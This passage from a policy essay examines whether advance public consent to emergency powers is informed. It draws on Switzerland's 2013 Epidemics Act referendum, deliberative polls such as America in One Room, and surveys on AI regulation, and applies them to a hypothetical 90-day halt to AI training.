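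The differences between cantons in the 2013 vote may not have reflected opinions about epidemic powers. In *Direct democracy in Switzerland*, Milic and Mueller (2013) accounted for 78% of the variation using only the share of German speakers, the strength of left-wing parties and income per person. Those characteristics change slowly and could produce a similar pattern in votes on many questions about the state. Totals for cantons also can't show whether individuals kept their opinions. VOX interviewed its respondents only once, so nobody knows how many 2013 yes voters would have said yes again in a second interview.

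### The vote on the five tests

Anyone who voted on the Act knew it existed, so the Act passes the first test easily, but Article 7 does not. The explanation in the official booklet left it out, and only one voter in ten mentioned the Federal Council's powers in an epidemic when asked what the Act was about.

Voters' understanding was also poor, even by the modest standard that research ethics sets for patients in clinical trials. To meet that standard, voters needed to know that the government could close businesses and schools across the country and that the law set no deadline for reopening them, but not how Articles 6 and 7 differed. Some voters surely knew this, since BAG and Swissinfo had both explained the three situations, but nothing in the survey suggests that most did.

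Whether people would have given the same answer again is unknown. The pattern across cantons is mildly encouraging, at least outside French-speaking Switzerland.

The vote was weakest in offering real alternatives. A single yes or no covered hospital infections, antibiotic resistance, data protection, vaccination and emergency powers, so a voter couldn't accept the rest and reject only Article 7, the power to act in an extraordinary situation. More seriously, a no vote wouldn't have removed that power, because the 1970 law and the constitution would still have provided it.

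The Swiss did best on the fifth test. They had several chances to punish the government when voting on other laws, and they took none of them. This evidence is indirect, but a public that felt deceived about the Epidemics Act would probably have used at least one of those votes to protest.

The same could easily happen with the 90-day halt to AI training. Suppose a legislature puts it into a long bill that also requires chatbots to check users' ages. Opponents force a referendum, and the campaign is almost entirely about age checks. If 60% vote yes but only a tenth of voters know that the bill allows a halt, the minister who later orders one will have a sound legal basis, but most of the public will be hearing of the power for the first time.

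### Three readings of one vote

The 2013 vote strongly supports the view that advance consent is mostly nominal. Many Swiss voters misunderstood part of the law they were judging, like the Americans who took the Monetary Control Act for a law against inflation. They did so even after an official campaign and with access to the full text, which is much more help than any pollster gives.

On the opposing view, the voters knew what mattered. They wanted a government they trusted to protect them in an epidemic, many were prepared to accept compulsion if protection required it, and in 2020 they got roughly what they had asked for. This view explains well why the public later backed the government. It explains consent to closures less convincingly, because we can infer little from people's wish for protection about how much they would give up for it.

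Supporters of delegation would say that the public vote was a bonus, because parliament had examined the Act for nearly two years and approved it overwhelmingly, and voters could hold the authorities to account afterwards. But under Article 7, the Federal Council makes the decision. Parliament elects the Council's members, but it was not there to supervise them in March 2020, because it had broken off its spring session on 15 March, the day before the declaration, and did not meet again until May.

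The sceptics have the stronger argument on Article 7, because the Swiss consented only nominally to an open-ended power to close the country. Their consent to stronger protection against epidemics seems to have been real and fairly durable.

### The next revision

The government concluded from the pandemic that the Act needed improving. In November 2023 it published a draft for consultation with an explanatory report, *Teilrevision des Epidemiengesetzes* (2023). A revised bill went to parliament on 20 August 2025, according to SAMW / FMH's *Prävention und Behandlung übertragbarer Krankheiten* (2026), a legal guide for doctors. The Council of States, the smaller chamber, had scheduled a debate on the bill for 22 September 2026. The Act of 2013, with its three situations, remains in force.

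Many of the changes concern the special situation, in which the federal government and the cantons had often disagreed about who was responsible. The Federal Council would formally declare when such a situation begins and ends, and would involve the cantons in setting the goals of the response. A committee of the Council of States wants to make the rules on compulsory vaccination more precise, and GDK is content to keep it as an option. The bill includes rules on financial aid for companies that suffer from measures under Article 7. GDK opposes these rules because it thinks companies that expect a rescue will prepare less.

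If parliament passes the bill, opponents could again force a referendum, this time among voters who remember the spring of 2020. The Federal Council could help those voters by naming the extraordinary situation on the first page of the booklet and listing what it closed then, for how long, and who paid.

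## Whether organised deliberation makes advance consent better informed

Swiss voters had the full text of the Epidemics Act in 2013, but few had much reason to study it when each vote was one among millions. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) suggest using smaller groups. People have more reason to form an opinion carefully when it is one of a few hundred, or one of a dozen around a table.

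### How people deliberate

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, devised the deliberative poll to find out what the public would think about an issue if it had the time and information to consider it properly. A deliberative poll has six steps:

1. Researchers draw a random sample of the public and survey it before giving it any information.
2. They send participants a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee whose members disagree with each other has already checked it for accuracy and balance.
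3. Participants meet, usually for a long weekend, in small groups that the researchers assign at random. Trained moderators take each group through the arguments without revealing their own views.
4. Each group agrees on questions, and a panel of experts or politicians with opposing views answers them.
5. Participants complete the first survey again, in private.
6. Where possible, a control group completes both surveys without the briefing or the discussions, so that researchers can separate the effect of the weekend from the effect of the news.

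A citizens' assembly also starts with a random selection, but its members usually meet over several weekends and work towards joint recommendations. British Columbia's had about 160 members. An assembly could recommend shortening a proposed 90-day halt to AI training to 30 days, whereas participants in a deliberative poll can only rate the proposals they are given. However, poll participants never have to reach agreement or vote in front of each other.

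In a policymaking simulation, a method developed by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, each person spends about 20 minutes alone online reading a briefing, rating arguments from both sides and then making a recommendation. This is a cheap way to question thousands of people, but participants cannot question experts or raise arguments that the designers left out. Fishkin and colleagues point out that when researchers tested the parts of a deliberative poll separately, information alone changed opinions little or not at all. A simulation provides arguments as well as information, so it may do somewhat better.

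### A weekend in Dallas

America in One Room is one of the best-documented deliberative polls. In September 2019, 523 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in groups of about 13. They rated 47 proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the weekend, as did a control group of 844.

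Some opinions changed substantially. The share of Republicans who wanted the country to accept fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%. On 20 of the 26 proposals that most divided the parties, the average Republican and the average Democrat ended up significantly closer together. Opinions in the control group hardly changed.

Most of the effect of deliberation had disappeared ten months later. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) averaged each participant's answers to 26 divisive questions into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative).

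| Issue | Before | After the weekend | July 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| All five | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

Between 72% and 85% of the average shift in views on immigration, foreign policy and the economy had disappeared. Views on health care barely moved back, but the lasting effect on the overall score seemed to disappear when the researchers compared participants with the control group.

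Fishkin and colleagues don't think this undermines the method. They want to know what people think while the arguments are fresh, and they expect memories to fade once participants return to their usual friends and news. This is a good defence of a poll that advises a government on next month's decision, but a weaker one of advance consent, because the event may not happen for years. If participants approved the 90-day law on a Sunday and had returned to their earlier views by the following summer, a minister couldn't rely on their approval in 2032. The Dallas participants had also lived through the start of a pandemic and months of an election campaign, so some may have changed their minds for good reasons and not simply because they had forgotten the arguments. That would weaken any claim by the minister that Sunday's opinion was the better one.

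Participants' interest in politics lasted longer than their opinions. In July 2020 they were following the presidential campaign more closely than the control group and were more likely to know which party controlled each house of Congress. In October, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 points among participants and 3.8 points in the control group.

Not all of that difference can be due to the weekend, because participants were slightly more liberal from the start and more of them had degrees. Fishkin and colleagues used the control group to predict how each participant would vote, given her background and earlier opinions. They still found more support for Biden than predicted, mainly among people with scores between 3 and 5. But they were evaluating an event they had organised, so a replication by outsiders would be valuable. If the effect is real, deliberation might help people follow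 an emergency when it comes, even if they no longer remember what they thought of the plan.

### What people have deliberated about in AI

In summer 2025 the Maryland researchers ran a policymaking simulation with 1,202 American adults from opt-in panels. They told respondents that some experts feared highly autonomous AI could escape human control and cause massive harm, that other experts thought this exaggerated, and that the survey would return to such concerns later. The questionnaire, published as Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), covers deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio), autonomous weapons, and AI that makes decisions on matters such as loans and medical claims. It never returns to the concerns about losing control, so the survey has no result on what to do about uncontrollable AI.

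Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is still informative about present uses of AI. After reading the arguments, 79% of respondents wanted AI that makes important decisions about people to pass a government-run test before anyone could use it. The first argument in favour convinced 83% and the first argument against convinced 60%, so at least 43% found both convincing. The arguments against such rules convinced between 59% and 69%, and those in favour between 77% and 84%. Many respondents had considerations on both sides, as Zaller and Feldman would expect, but at least they had all just read the same arguments.

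Nobody can tell whether the exercise changed anyone's mind, because the researchers didn't ask for opinions beforehand. An ordinary poll by the AI Policy Institute found similar support (78%) for mandatory safety standards over no regulation. In the Maryland exercise, only 70% of respondents rated the testing proposal as better than "just tolerable", so at least 9% favoured a rule that they found tolerable at best.

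An earlier Maryland simulation came closer to asking about a contingency. In the Program for Public Consultation's *Artificial Intelligence: A National Survey of Registered Voters* (2024), 77% of 3,610 voters wanted the United States to work towards a treaty on large-scale AI, with an international agency to inspect projects. One aim of the treaty was to ensure that human operators could always shut a system down if it got out of control. Respondents had read that more than half of the AI experts in one survey saw at least a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes, and that other experts called such fears unrealistic. The danger was in the future, but the proposed rules were permanent, and the researchers didn't ask what a government should be allowed to do once a system had escaped control.

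Deliberative polls on AI have mostly dealt with products and services. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 event at which 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed a Colorado law on decision-making algorithms. The following month, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, at a forum the lab ran with six companies, including Meta and Microsoft. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance. They were more open to those uses if, for example, the agent needed the user's approval before completing an action.

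That is conditional agreement on terms the participants had discussed, so people can evidently deliberate about accepting something only if certain conditions hold. But the condition was a safeguard in a product, not an emergency. Meta's website lists two earlier forums, which were also about how AI should behave towards users. The 2023 forum had 1,545 participants from four countries, and the 2024 forum had 887 from five.

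The EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* describes how 40 randomly selected residents of French-speaking Switzerland made 20 proposals on AI in 2025, centred on privacy, transparency and human control. At the end, the residents remarked without prompting that AI might be developing too fast for politics, and they urged the authorities to anticipate future changes. The EPFL AI Center put these remarks at the front of the report. In spring 2026, a one-day University of Edinburgh event gathered 99 people from government, health care, finance, universities and the wider public to discuss subjects such as AI skills and health data.

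DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* counts more than 1,000 deliberative assemblies worldwide, so organisers have plenty of experience with the method. But none appears to have told a random sample of people that an AI system had crossed a dangerous threshold and asked them what the government should be allowed to do next.

The closest work on this question is a proposal. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) calls for a global citizens' assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments, to help set the pace of AI development. Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, argue that companies and countries would slow down together if each could trust the others to do so, and that evaluators the companies bring in themselves can't create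 that trust. The campaign Citizens' Track on AI also wants citizens' deliberation to be part of international AI governance.

### Who chooses the question

Whoever writes the briefing can influence participants' answers. Organisers try to prevent this by having people on opposing sides review it, and the Maryland researchers revised their text after experts on each side read it. In Dallas, participants could also send questions to neutral fact-checkers. More than 90% of them strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group, although people may not notice skilful influence.

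Reviewers can correct a biased briefing more easily than a narrow agenda. Meta's 2024 forum asked how AI agents should provide "proactive, personalized experiences to users", which assumes that they should. Participants could have had balanced information and still had no chance to say that they wanted no such agents. A government promoting a 90-day law could similarly ask an assembly how to run a halt instead of whether to allow one.

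An AI emergency adds another difficulty because experts disagree about the basic facts. A briefing that gives a 5% chance of disaster may produce a different result from one that gives a chance of one in a million, and reviewers can't say which figure is right. At best, organisers can include both figures and let participants question the people who produced them. That is a good reason to prefer a deliberative poll or an assembly to a simulation for this subject.

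### Thirteen people around a table

Cass Sunstein has argued that discussion often makes groups more extreme. If most members already lean one way, they hear more arguments for that side, and some adopt stronger views to match the others. A group that starts out nervous about AI could become much more afraid after discussing it.

Fishkin and colleagues reply that a deliberative poll weakens both pressures. The briefing supplies arguments that the group might not have thought of, random assignment mixes people who would rarely talk to each other, and nobody has to reveal a final opinion. The Dallas results support their view, though not on every question. The gap between the parties on the Green New Deal, a plan for large investments in infrastructure and renewable energy, grew from 4.59 to 4.98 points, a change that could be due to chance.

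These protections may work less well for AI. In Dallas, Republicans and Democrats could challenge each other in the same room. But in a Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans were concerned when asked about AI and human survival. With random assignment, a group of 13 would have nine or ten concerned members on average, and about 28% of groups would have two or fewer unconcerned members. Most of the case against a halt would have to come from the briefing and the experts.

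Fishkin and colleagues also expected the parties to move closer because partisans had rarely considered the other side's arguments seriously. Few people have heard the arguments for or against an emergency halt, so the Dallas results offer little guidance on how their opinions would change.

### Whether a sample can consent for everyone

A random sample of about 500 people can show what an informed public would think to within roughly four percentage points, if those who accept the invitation are typical of those who don't. But this doesn't mean that anyone else has agreed. The more a weekend changes participants' minds, the less their views resemble those of the people they are supposed to represent. After the Dallas event, 34% of Republican participants wanted fewer refugees, but Republicans elsewhere had no reason to move from 65%. A government that followed the participants would be overruling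 most Republicans on the grounds that they would have thought differently if they had attended.

Cristina Lafont's objection to blind deference could apply here too. Defenders of deliberative polls can answer that citizens have a reason to expect they would have agreed with the participants, who were a random selection of people like them. That seems right, and it makes the participants' opinion excellent advice. But the participants' agreement isn't other citizens' consent, just as a patient hasn't agreed to an operation because someone very like her agreed to it after a weekend with the surgeons.

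A deliberative poll on the 90-day law would be better at showing that public consent is nominal than at making it informed. Suppose an ordinary poll finds 60% support. If support among participants falls to 40% by the end of the weekend, the minister can no longer fairly claim that the public backs the law, since much of its support evidently depended on people not having thought about it. If support rises to 75%, she has learned that most people would probably approve of the law if they studied it, but they still haven't done so.

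### Pamphlets and referendums

One remedy is to give the participants' reasons to everyone else. In Oregon, panels of about two dozen voters have studied some ballot measures and written a one-page statement on each for the official voters' pamphlet. Kristinn Már and John Gastil found in survey experiments that reading such a statement improved people's knowledge, even of facts that didn't suit their side. This is encouraging if the statement covers what matters. The official Swiss booklet of 2013 might have been more useful with a single page that began with the government's power to close businesses.

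Ireland has gone further by letting the whole electorate decide after an assembly deliberates. Between November 2016 and April 2017, an assembly of 99 citizens and a judge considered the country's near-total constitutional ban on abortion. Of the members who voted, 64% favoured allowing abortion for any reason, at least early in pregnancy. In May 2018, 66.4% of voters approved removing the ban. Voters had also approved same-sex marriage in 2015, after a convention of citizens and politicians recommended it.

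The similar percentages don't show that the assembly persuaded the country. A representative assembly would have reached much the same result as the electorate even if neither had influenced the other. Irish voters have also rejected proposals that followed an assembly. In March 2024, 67.7% voted against changing the constitution's wording on the family, and 73.9% voted against changing its wording on care. Another assembly had recommended reforms in both areas, although the government had departed from its recommendations when drafting the text.

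The referendum is valuable whether or not the assembly persuades anyone, because it gives a vote to people who weren't in the assembly. An assembly could also improve the choice on the ballot paper. If the Swiss had held one before 2013, its members might have asked for a separate vote on the power to close businesses.

Another remedy is to let far more people deliberate. A million participants in groups of 13 would need about 77,000 moderators, which is why researchers at Stanford have developed an online platform that moderates discussions automatically. Such software could make deliberation on this scale affordable, but many people might still decline to take part, and whoever designed the software would have some influence over every group.

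Eighteen months passed between the Irish assembly's first meeting on abortion and the referendum, but a government facing a dangerous AI system might have only days. The public would therefore have to deliberate before the emergency, and many participants might have returned to their old opinions by the time it came. A government could partly solve this by keeping the same participants on call. If a system crossed the threshold, they could meet online within two or three days, hear the test results and say whether they still supported the halt. They would need a reminder of the arguments, but they would already know what the law allowed. Legislators would have the participants' answer before voting on whether to continue the halt.
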